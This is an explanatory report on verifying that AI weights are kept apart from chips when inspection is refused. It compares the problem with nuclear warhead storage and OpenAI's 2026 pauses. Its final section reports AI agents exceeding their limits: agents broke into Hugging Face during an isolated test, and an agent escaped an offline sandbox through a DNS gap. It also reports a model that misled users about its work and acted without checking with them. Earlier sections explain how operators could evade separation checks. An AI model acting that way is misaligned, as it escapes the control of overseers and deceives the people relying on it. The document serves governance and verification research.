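# Verifying that AI model weights are kept apart from the hardware that could run them, when inspection is refused

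## What separation means and what an outsider would have to check

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. The file does nothing by itself. To run the model, somebody has to load the weights into the memory of suitable chips and supply an input, from which the chips compute an output. Engineers call this step inference, and it produces every chatbot reply. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model, even if they had no part in training it.

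Large models run on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which have their own fast memory and exchange data over fast cables. Deployment compute means enough of these chips, with their memory and network, to run a trained model at useful scale. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

A model needs both its weights and chips to run, so its owner can take it out of use by keeping the two apart. Separation means that given weights are not on deployment compute and cannot quickly reach it. Two rival states might promise each other this in an AI agreement, or a company might promise it for a model it considers too dangerous to run but would rather not delete. In either case, somebody outside will want evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls the party whose compliance is in question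 the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. In an agreement between two states, each state may be both prover and verifier.

Provers often have reasons to refuse inspection, since information that proves compliance can also help an attacker. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. They expect a similar problem with AI chips, because a military that depends on the chips will not want a rival to know where they all are.

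Most published work on verifying AI agreements deals only in passing with whether a finished model is kept off the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) looks at ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers deployment as well as training, but only where it occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. A verifier of separation would therefore have to borrow tools designed for other purposes.

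### A model that fits on a portable drive

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). This is a realistic size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 812 gigabytes (GB), with 405 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

Servers in AI data centres commonly exchange data over links of 400 gigabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so the time to send the whole model over one such link is

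$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{4 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bits per second}} = 20\ \text{seconds}.$$

The same file fits on a consumer portable drive. A good one reads about a gigabyte per second, so copying the file to a server takes roughly 17 minutes. Storing each parameter in four bits halves the file's size and all of these times, but somewhat lowers the quality of the outputs.

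The chips are much harder to carry away. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 of them, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each (1,280 GB) can run one copy of the model with some room for working data. Serving a large population, or doing research with thousands of copies at once, takes many thousands of chips. The value of separation therefore depends on which danger the parties fear. If they fear one small team using the model to design a weapon, even two servers in a basement may be too many, and almost no method for monitoring large fleets will detect them.

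### Three claims in one promise

"We keep the weights apart" sounds like a single statement. A verifier has to break it into three:

1. These machines hold no such weights.
2. The weights exist only at declared places.
3. No undeclared machines could run them.

The claim about what certain machines hold concerns their memory, which has a fixed physical capacity. In principle, a verifier can query that memory and time the responses, or fill it with other data until there is no room for anything else, which is the idea behind proofs that a prover has wiped a memory.

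The claim about undeclared machines is also about physical objects, in this case chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that computing hardware is physical, detectable and measurable, and that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Because the supply of chips is finite, a verifier can set an upper limit on a country's undeclared chips by subtracting the number it can account for from the number it has acquired. If there is good evidence that a country has acquired one million chips, and its government can account for 990,000, at most 10,000 remain for forbidden use, enough to run 625 copies of the 1 TB model at sixteen chips each. Harack and colleagues warn that secret production would make the starting total wrong. Their partial answer is that money and skilled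 people tied up in known chip production are not available for secret production.

No such subtraction works for the file, because copying it uses up nothing, leaves the original unchanged, and need not leave any trace that an outsider could find later. A commitment (a short fingerprint, or hash, computed from the data) lets a verifier confirm that a file shown today is the same file the prover committed to last year, but it does not show how many other copies exist. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. They treat this as an example of a wider asymmetry: a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence of many kinds.

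Even inspectors with full access to every declared site could not rule out a copy of the weights on a drive hidden elsewhere. Refusing inspection makes it much harder to check the hardware, but it matters less for the claim that no other copies exist, because inspectors could never have confirmed that claim.

The best available substitute is an unbroken history of custody that starts when training ends. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside the data centre that trained it, or in a small number of others, so that everyone knows where it can run. They guess that this needs one to five years of preparation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise mentions hardware-enforced custody as a possible basis for verifiable commitments about deployment. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that capping outgoing data also limits theft. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre,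 nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, or 1% of the 1 TB file. But engineers mostly developed these measures to stop thieves, assuming that the data centre's owner would cooperate. When the owner is the suspect, the suspect controls the security. Scher and Thiergart recognise this problem and call for security that holds against the country operating the site, perhaps through international collaboration. Custody arrangements also can't cover copies made before they began.

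A verifier may not need all three claims. If the declared machines hold no forbidden weights and there are no undeclared machines, a hidden copy has nothing to run on. The verifier can therefore shift much of the proof from the file to the chips. But the declared machines have to stay free of those weights, and a machine without them can load the model into memory in a few minutes.

### Partial separation

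Separating every powerful model from every powerful chip would shut down much of the AI industry, so a realistic promise would cover only some models, sites or chips, or last only for a limited time.

| Limit of the promise | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| By model | One named model, or all models above some threshold | Other models, including close relatives of the named one |
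| By site | Chips in listed buildings | Chips elsewhere, and any cable or courier between sites |
| By share of the fleet | A fixed fraction of the prover's chips | The remaining chips, which may run anything |
| By period | A set number of months or years | Everything afterwards, and preparations in the meantime |

An agreement that covers a single model has to define that model, which is hard because changing even one weight completely changes the file's hash. A hash check would miss a version that an engineer had trained a little further or compressed to four bits per weight, even though it would do nearly the same work. The agreement would need a definition broad enough to cover such versions, and the verifier would need a way to test whether two models are similar, which is harder than comparing hashes.

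Fast networks weaken a rule that only requires weights and chips to be kept at different sites. A cable can carry the weights to a building full of chips a thousand kilometres away in 20 seconds.

A limit set as a share of the fleet can leave many chips exempt. If a prover with 100,000 chips sets aside 95% of them, the other 5,000 can hold 312 copies of the 1 TB model. In a worked example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, the fleet is sixteen times larger after two years, and the exempt 5% has grown to 80,000 chips, nearly as many as the whole fleet had at the start. An absolute ceiling on exempt chips would prevent this growth.

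A promise with an end date becomes weaker as that date approaches. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers who are confident an agreement will lapse can spend its last months preparing for what comes next. Under a separation agreement, they might copy the weights to convenient places and test the software that will serve them.

### How far in the verifier gets

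Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose cooperation they require: some a state can use alone, some need the suspected country to grant access, and some depend on rules about chip design. When the prover refuses inspection, it is more useful to sort methods by how far the verifier or its equipment gets into the prover's buildings, which gives four levels.

At the lowest level, the verifier only observes from outside. Satellites can detect buildings and waste heat, customs and financial records can show chip purchases, grid data can show power use, and insiders may talk. This is evidence about chips and data centres, and a determined prover can weaken it. Wasil and colleagues list underground halls, cooling that releases heat into a large body of water, and older chips as ways to do so. Only an informant or a successful hack could reveal which file is in a machine's memory.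 Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that such methods help rival states learn roughly what each other is doing, but do not give reliable knowledge of each other's computations.

One step up, the prover makes declarations and its machines answer questions remotely, without anyone entering the building. The prover may state how many chips it owns and where they are, publish commitments to its weights, or let the verifier send a challenge, an unpredictable question that a machine must answer before a deadline. Some chips can also produce an attestation, a statement about their own software or state that they sign with a key built into the hardware. Declarations are useful even from an untrusted prover because they are specific enough for other evidence to contradict. However, the verifier cannot see where remote answers come from. If the prover extracts a chip's signing key, a risk Scher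 and Thiergart raise for chips that report their own location, another machine can sign in its place.

At the third level, the prover accepts instruments inside the building but no later visits. These could include a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable, or a limiter, which caps the cable's data rate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could fit to existing hardware and that would report their readings and whether anyone had tampered with them. These devices measure power and traffic without access to the computation itself.

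Inspection is the highest level, in which people on site examine hardware, files or records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. It also cites an assurance scale by Brundage and colleagues, who consider their highest levels not yet feasible. The top level of that scale adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception.

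Proposals described as non-intrusive often require more physical access than the word suggests. They keep code and data secret, but somebody still has to install or guard equipment. The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart favour require no access to code, but they do require physical inspections and security cameras. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, network taps and sensors send their data to small computing clusters that both sides must be able to secure physically. Harack and colleagues describe sensors that would reveal nothing about the computations in a data centre, but they assume that inspectors examine the hardware intensively at the start and return when the prover replaces failed parts, when the verifier issues a challenge, and at random.

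Instruments are hard to rely on if inspectors cannot return after installing them. Large clusters break down often, and each repair gives the prover a legitimate reason to open a sealed rack. After a few hundred such openings, the verifier has a log of broken seals and no way to tell repairs from cheating. Some provers who refuse regular inspection may still accept a single installation, particularly in a new building that does not yet contain any secrets.

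### Hidden copies, hidden chips and convertible hardware

A prover who wants to keep the option of cheating can hold it in reserve in different ways.

Hidden copies are undeclared copies of the weights. They cost almost nothing to keep, and a verifier should probably assume that they exist.

Hidden chips are undeclared machines able to run a model. Baker and colleagues distinguish secret data centres from large collections of chips scattered over many places. Estimates of how many chips a state could hide use both supply figures and satellite images. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, partly because many small sites can increasingly work together as one. They also note that running a model typically takes less computing power than training it. A hidden reserve too small to train an impressive model may therefore be large enough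 to run an existing one. If the model runs on consumer hardware, they think controlling all such hardware is likely infeasible.

Convertible hardware consists of openly declared chips in permitted use, such as serving an approved chatbot. With one hidden copy of the weights, the prover could run the forbidden model on these chips by stopping the current program, overwriting the memory and starting another. This is likely to be by far the largest of the reserves in any country where ordinary AI services continue, and counting chips does nothing to reduce it.

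### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from a decision to break the arrangement to running the model at scale. The term comes from nuclear verification, where it means roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon, and where, as Harack and colleagues note, it affects how often checks have to take place. An arrangement gives real protection if

$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}},$$

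that is, if the verifier can notice the breach and do something about it before the model is running at scale.

With a hidden drive and a convertible fleet, the left-hand side is tiny. Reading the drive takes 17 minutes. If each server that has the file copies it to one more, the number of copies doubles every 20 seconds and reaches about a thousand after ten rounds, or a little over three minutes. Real networks and software are slower, but a competent team would still finish in hours or days. A prover with no spare or convertible chips would first have to build a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group, that put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one at twelve.

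A verifier who can never prove that the hidden drive is absent can still try to slow the transfer of weights from the drive to the chips. Suppose that the prover's chips are divided into groups, and that each group can be reached only through a 1 megabit per second link. Scher and Thiergart calculate this limit to stop separate groups from training a model together, but they note that Llama would take about 75 days to load at that speed. The 1 TB model would take about 93. If a monitor on the link reports every week, and a continuous transfer stands out from normal traffic, the verifier learns of the breach about twelve weeks before the 1 TB model finishes loading, even without finding the drive.

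The twelve-week delay holds only if the slow link is the only way in. A technician who connects a fast cable, or plugs the drive itself into a free socket, cuts the delay to the time the rewiring takes, which is hours for one group of chips and perhaps weeks for a large fleet. Scher and Thiergart also concede that nobody could work with the limit always in force. They suggest opening a fast connection periodically, for instance every 48 hours, so that operators can load large files, but the forbidden file could come in the same way.

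How much delay is enough depends on what the verifier could do in that time. Gan models two AI powers that have paused development, one of them six months behind. The time available to answer a secret advance is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the delay in putting a response into effect. In the worked example, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 by month 24, because chips keep accumulating while research stands still. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate any real country's position. They also overstate the time available in the case of separation, because the follower in the model still has research to do. A prover that has stored finished weights can break out as soon as it has fetched the file, cleared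 the chips and loaded them.

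## Nuclear warheads stored apart from missiles

For decades, nuclear-armed states have stored warheads apart from the delivery vehicles, such as missiles or aircraft, that carry them to their targets. A state that does this cannot strike at once, and rivals may notice when it brings the two back together. Those rivals have mostly had to judge from outside whether the two were apart, which makes this the closest precedent for keeping weights away from chips.

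### Bunkers, fences and convoys

The United States and Russia keep warheads fitted to many of their long-range missiles, but in peacetime neither country loads nuclear bombs onto aircraft or fits warheads to its shorter-range missiles (Podvig, *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, 2023). Many of these bombs and shorter-range weapons are tactical, or non-strategic, which roughly means they are for use on a battlefield or within a region.

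A warhead can be stored very close to its delivery vehicle. In 2023 the United States had about 230 tactical nuclear weapons, all versions of the B61 bomb, with about 100 in Europe. Crews at air bases there keep the bombs in vaults sunk into the floors of aircraft shelters, up to four to a vault, so a bomb may lie a few metres below the aircraft that would carry it. An aircraft on the highest alert, with its bombs already loaded, can take off in less than 15 minutes. Loading bombs from the vault probably takes longer than that.

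Russia has about 1,800 tactical weapons and keeps them farther away. About 35 local storage sites serve particular bases, each at a distance from the airfield or missile garrison. Twelve national sites supply these local ones, in one case from more than 1,000 km away. To use a missile warhead, troops from a special directorate of the defence ministry take it out of storage in its container, drive it to a meeting point and fit it to the missile there. Podvig argues that a weapon stored at or near its delivery vehicle should count as deployed, because troops can load it quickly. An agreement on AI weights would also have to define what counts as near, although for a file the speed of the connection matters more than the distance.

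Satellite images show a security fence around the weapons shelters at five of the six European bases believed to host American bombs. The sixth, Volkel in the Netherlands, has no such fence. At Soltsy air base in Russia, the nuclear store has a rectangular perimeter that the store for ordinary munitions lacks. Satellites can also detect the convoys that guard warheads on the road, but their images can't show whether a bunker is full or empty. A report that six of eleven shelters at Volkel held bombs in 2019 came from study flashcards that American soldiers had put on public apps.

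### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw whole categories of tactical nuclear weapons, and challenged the Soviet Union to do something similar. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, responded the next day. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls them "unilateral-reciprocal", because each side acted on its own while inviting the other to follow. There was no treaty, and *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) notes that the pledges included no provisions for transparency.

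Some of what followed was easy to see. An earlier study of the same title by Koch (2012) describes how bomber crews at Grand Forks in North Dakota started their aircraft on the morning after Bush's speech and taxied them out of the alert parking area. Crews at all 11 American strategic bomber bases did the same, and by evening the country had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

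The warheads were harder to track. The table draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, last reviewed in 2017.

| Pledge | Later evidence | What stayed in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US: bring home and destroy ground-launched short-range weapons | Withdrawal complete in 1992, destruction in 2003 | Little |
| US: no tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines or land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances" | Withdrawal complete in 1992 | Whether they would return in a crisis |
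| Soviet Union: destroy nuclear artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines | General statements by Russian officials | In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not reported the status of the shells and mines |
| Soviet Union: move naval tactical weapons to central storage | Russian statement in 2005 that all its tactical weapons were in central storage | No independent check |
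| Russia: destroy half of its air-defence warheads and a third of its sea-based ones, and halve its airborne stockpile | A Russian general's figures in 2007: cuts of 60%, 30% and 50% | The totals before and after |

In December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, and all three did so. What happened to the weapons inside Russia is much less clear.

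Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, because American military planning and purchasing are open enough for any independent observer to work this out. They think Russia probably did the same, but are much less confident because its processes are closed. Satellites can photograph both fleets, so the difference in confidence comes from how much each country reveals about itself. An AI developer that refuses inspection could earn some trust the same way, by publishing what it buys and how it uses its machines, but a government that keeps inspectors out will often keep those records secret too.

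Even if the Russian percentages are all accurate, they also can't be used to work out how many warheads Russia had left without a reliable starting total. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. The gap of about 9,700 is almost twice the nearly 5,000 tactical weapons that the United States had deployed overseas.

Podvig points out that Russia's claim to keep its weapons at centralised storage bases fits both the 12 national sites and the 35 or so local ones. The claim could be true even if many of the warheads were a short drive from their aircraft.

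Either side could also go back on the arrangement. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that the United States kept warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage until it decided in 2010 to retire them. In 1996 a Russian official said that the president's administration was considering a proposal from the military to reverse the 1991 commitments if a response to NATO's expansion was needed.

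The pledges had such large effects partly because both governments wanted the withdrawals anyway. Bush worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up. According to Sokov and Potter, Soviet officials had much the same fear, particularly about weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. The episode shows that states can separate warheads from their delivery vehicles on a large scale without verification when each sees a benefit, but it is much weaker evidence about how a state that would rather cheat would act.

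### Showing that a bunker is empty

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied how to check such a withdrawal. Its approach avoids a problem that has held up proposals to count warheads directly. If a treaty capped the number of warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object presented for dismantling was a real warhead, because the owner could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. But measurements good enough to expose a dummy can also reveal how a real warhead works, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), no treaty has yet verified warheads themselves.

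Verifying that a building contains no warheads is simpler, because the inspectors only have to show that nothing inside could be one. The owner does not have to disclose how many warheads it has, what types they are or how they work. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification in Practice* states that verifying removal requires no access to sensitive information.

In March 2023 UNIDIR ran a trial inspection at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland, with help from the Swiss armed forces and Princeton University. The scenario was an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from stores near their delivery systems, and the inspectors had to check that the site's bunkers contained none.

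Each category of object in the bunkers had its own agreed test. At a NATO site, inspectors could rule out any container too small to hold a B61 bomb and look inside some larger ones. For a closed container, they could count the neutrons plutonium emits, but shielding can block these and uranium emits far fewer. The team therefore also tested a method that uses an outside radiation source, which is reasonable when nobody expects to find nuclear material in the container. Visual inspection worked surprisingly well, while the radiation sources required cumbersome safety precautions.

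All this still required a lot of access. The model rules allowed up to nine inspectors on site for up to 12 hours. They could walk the roads, check the buildings against a map and enter the bunkers they selected, where the host could cover sensitive equipment. The rules also let the host label some buildings "auxiliary" and keep inspectors out of them. After hosts refused entry several times during the exercise, Podvig concluded that the rules should drop this distinction and give inspectors the right to inspect every building inside the perimeter.

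The hours before the inspectors arrive are the weakest point. Under the model rules, inspectors announce their visit at least 24 hours before entering the country and name the site only after they arrive. The host then has an hour to stop moving large containers and covered vehicles at that site. But a cheating host could start clearing every site within reach as soon as the visit was announced, and might have up to 48 hours to do it.

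UNIDIR's partner, the Open Nuclear Network, tried to cover this period with commercial satellites. Two of the six providers it approached could supply suitable images. Over the 44 hours from the announcement to the inspectors' expected arrival, they took four pictures, three of them within half an hour of one another. One radar image seemed to show a vehicle moving during its ten-second exposure. Podvig accepts that satellites cannot monitor a site continuously, but argues that they can still deter cheating, because clearing a store would take several vehicles and a large security operation, and the host would never know which satellites were monitoring the site.

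Even a perfect inspection of one site could not rule out warheads elsewhere. To confirm that a country had none, inspectors would need the right to visit virtually any facility. Podvig can limit the visits to a few known sites because he assumes that states are responsible custodians who keep their warheads in special buildings with guards and proper maintenance. Historical satellite images make it hard to hide the construction of such buildings.

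Patton and Podvig go further and ask what a state could show without letting anyone in. They call this demonstrative verification. In one of their schemes, the state places heavy barriers or shipping containers in front of its warhead bunkers, and radar satellites check whether anyone has moved them. Unmoved barriers would show that nothing large had left through the bunker doors, but not that the warheads were inside to begin with. Radar satellites have a good record of measuring landslides and subsidence. There is less evidence that they can detect someone moving a small object and putting it back, so Patton and Podvig propose a field test with metal reflectors attached to the barriers.

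Their other scheme is for missile silos. Suppose a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It makes a list of 200 empty silos and publishes a separate commitment to each entry, which fixes the list without revealing it. Every six months, a public random source such as a lottery draw picks an entry. The state reveals which silo it is and opens the cover, either for satellites to photograph or on a livestream.

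If the state secretly had 150 missiles, 50 of the 200 silos on its list would be full, and each draw would have a 25% chance of exposing one. Over $n$ independent draws the chance of at least one exposure is

$$1 - 0.75^{n},$$

or about 68% after four draws, which take two years. The state could avoid this by emptying 50 silos before each draw and refilling them afterwards. Patton and Podvig think that so many missile movements would probably attract notice. They would make the draw a day before the demonstration, which they say is too late to remove a missile. That margin looks thin, since they put the removal of the warheads and then of the missile at several hours each.

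### The stockpiles nobody could find

None of these methods can find a warhead in an undeclared place. Negotiators ran into this problem while discussing a complete ban on nuclear weapons. On 10 May 1955, at the UN disarmament talks in London, the Soviet Union conceded that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret.

Sixteen days later, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, gave the US National Security Council a progress report. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower largely agreed with Stassen's staff that an agreement to ban nuclear weapons was unlikely to remove the danger. But he thought they had given too little attention to controlling the means of delivery, such as planes, submarines and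 intercontinental missiles.

Old stocks were a problem because a small accounting error could hide a large number of bombs. Suppose a state had produced 100 tonnes of plutonium, and inspectors could reconstruct that total to within 1%. A tonne could go undetected, which would be enough for 125 bombs at eight kilograms each.

A limit on future production did not solve this either. In 1957 the United States proposed to stop making nuclear material for weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957), Stassen reported that the Soviets were worried because the proposal let countries keep building weapons from material they already had. Britain and France were suspicious for the same reason. An AI agreement that only stopped new training would leave a similar gap, because it would not cover models developers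 had already trained.

Later treaties took the course that Eisenhower had asked for. From the 1970s, American and Soviet agreements limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites could count, and used agreed rules to estimate how many warheads they carried. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually fitted to long-range missiles. Inspectors could use neutron counters to confirm that an object on a missile was not nuclear. But the treaty did not limit warheads in storage or require either side to say how many it had. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

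For half a century, the two countries accepted not knowing how many warheads the other had in storage, because they could limit what would carry them. In an AI agreement, counting chips would serve the same purpose as counting missiles.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspections of suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' figures. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground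 tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

Inspections also give inspectors a chance to spy. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state will not limit its weapons unless it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But that access can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

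This conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and do not look like anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits one may also learn valuable trade secrets. An emptied warhead bunker is an even easier case than a silo, since an inspector would find few secrets left in it. A working AI data centre seems closer to the fermenter. It is large and visible from outside, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, research teams and intelligence agencies.

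Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China, in which each would declare its large training runs and let the other monitor them. He does not discuss keeping finished weights away from chips, but anyone verifying that separation would need information from the same buildings. He expects fear of spying to lead a state to restrict what monitors can see, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home would then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying.

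AI systems can speed this up by extracting more from the same data. A series of apparently harmless reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. The state under inspection must also consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

Political actors can use technical doubt to oppose an agreement, as they did in debates over verifying a nuclear test ban. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's work on those debates and gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable.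 Opponents of a separation agreement could make their case even more easily, because nobody can rule out a hidden copy of the weights.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the state under inspection should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relies on such a system, a technical body would test how much it leaks when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. Daley also wants the parties to jointly test possible ways of cheating before their negotiating positions become fixed, so that claims about evasion rest on evidence. He hopes these measures would slow the cycle of suspicion, but does not expect them to stop it. He points to work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks,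 and admits that nobody knows whether the approach would work against a state.

Separation seems fairly well suited to filtering, because the verifier needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether the forbidden weights are on these machines. But a device that checks this directly has to examine the machines' memory, which also holds the owner's other secrets. Filtering might satisfy a government that objects to what inspectors would learn, but one that will not allow any foreign equipment into the building would still have no reason to agree.

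### Where the comparison fails

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the nuclear comparison, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability, and the rivalry over it as a contest for inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This objection is strong against counting models but weaker against counting chips, which are among the inputs the institute lists. However, chips have many legitimate uses, so leaving them idle would cost a state far more than leaving a bunker empty.

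A more serious difference is that weights can be copied. When a state locks a warhead in a distant store, it has one fewer near its missiles, but when it locks away a file, copies may remain near the hardware. A barrier in front of a store of weights would therefore prove little, even if nobody ever moved the barrier. A verifier also could not assume that the owner keeps every copy in a special building, as Podvig assumes for warheads, because a drive needs neither a bunker nor a maintenance crew.

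Fitting a warhead to a missile also takes physical work. Troops have to open the store, truck the warhead to the missile and join the two with special equipment. Podvig expects that once states have separated their weapons, bringing them back together would be a deliberate and highly visible step. Loading a model onto chips that already run other models requires moving no equipment, and from outside it can look like ordinary data traffic. With 24 hours' notice, as under the Menzingen rules, a data centre operator could delete the forbidden weights from every machine and reload them after the inspectors left, without doing anything a satellite could photograph.

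## AI models that companies withheld or paused in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back trained models that they did not consider safe enough to release or keep running. Neither company promised to separate the models' weights from its chips. But their announcements resemble the nuclear pledges of 1991, because each company decided alone what to withdraw, and outsiders had little evidence beyond its word.

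### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI announced the smallest of its pauses on 20 July, in a post about a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company exposed new kinds of failure that its usual pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Only OpenAI's own staff lost access, so the public would probably not have known about the pause without the post.

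Also in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software. These agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. On 18 August OpenAI said that immediately after the incident it had paused research-cluster runs in which its most capable models could execute code. The technology site tbreak reported that the August pause covered training and not inference. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI stopped some inference by its researchers while customers kept their service. tbreak quoted Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called the announcement "the case for safety by press release".

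The widest pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes an agent in training that was meant to search only an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

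The scope of OpenAI's statement is unclear. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models but could still run them without tools. If it applies to training and evaluation too, some training could also have continued. OpenAI did not list the models in that statement, and on either reading their weights could have stayed loaded on its chips throughout.

The pause lasted 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted training and "internal inference" on 1 October. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought that the models were still idle.

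During the pause, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this kind of testing took a vast amount of computing power. None of the three reports names the models behind the agents. Measuring the data centres' electricity use would have shown that chips were running, but not whether they were running a paused model.

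OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. But a developer that abandons a training run usually still has checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and IANS does not report that OpenAI deleted any.

Since October the company has trained its most capable models without internet access. This protects other people's systems from a running model, which is a different aim from keeping the model off the chips. Cutting off access is also hard. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurement, logging and checking users' identities, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

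### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best public model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes continued tasks without checking with the user, even when it was using outside tools in risky ways. OpenAI said that the cancellation had nothing to do with the pause in training.

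OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding tool. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* quotes Jain as saying that the company sets an extremely high standard for what it ships to users. That standard does not determine whether OpenAI's own researchers may run the model.

OpenAI kept the weights and hopes to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the network after its initial training on a huge body of text, before the further training that shapes its behavior. The initial training usually takes a large share of the computing power. OpenAI's plan is reasonable if the misleading reports came from the later training, which a developer can redo. But engineers have to load the base model onto chips to train it further.

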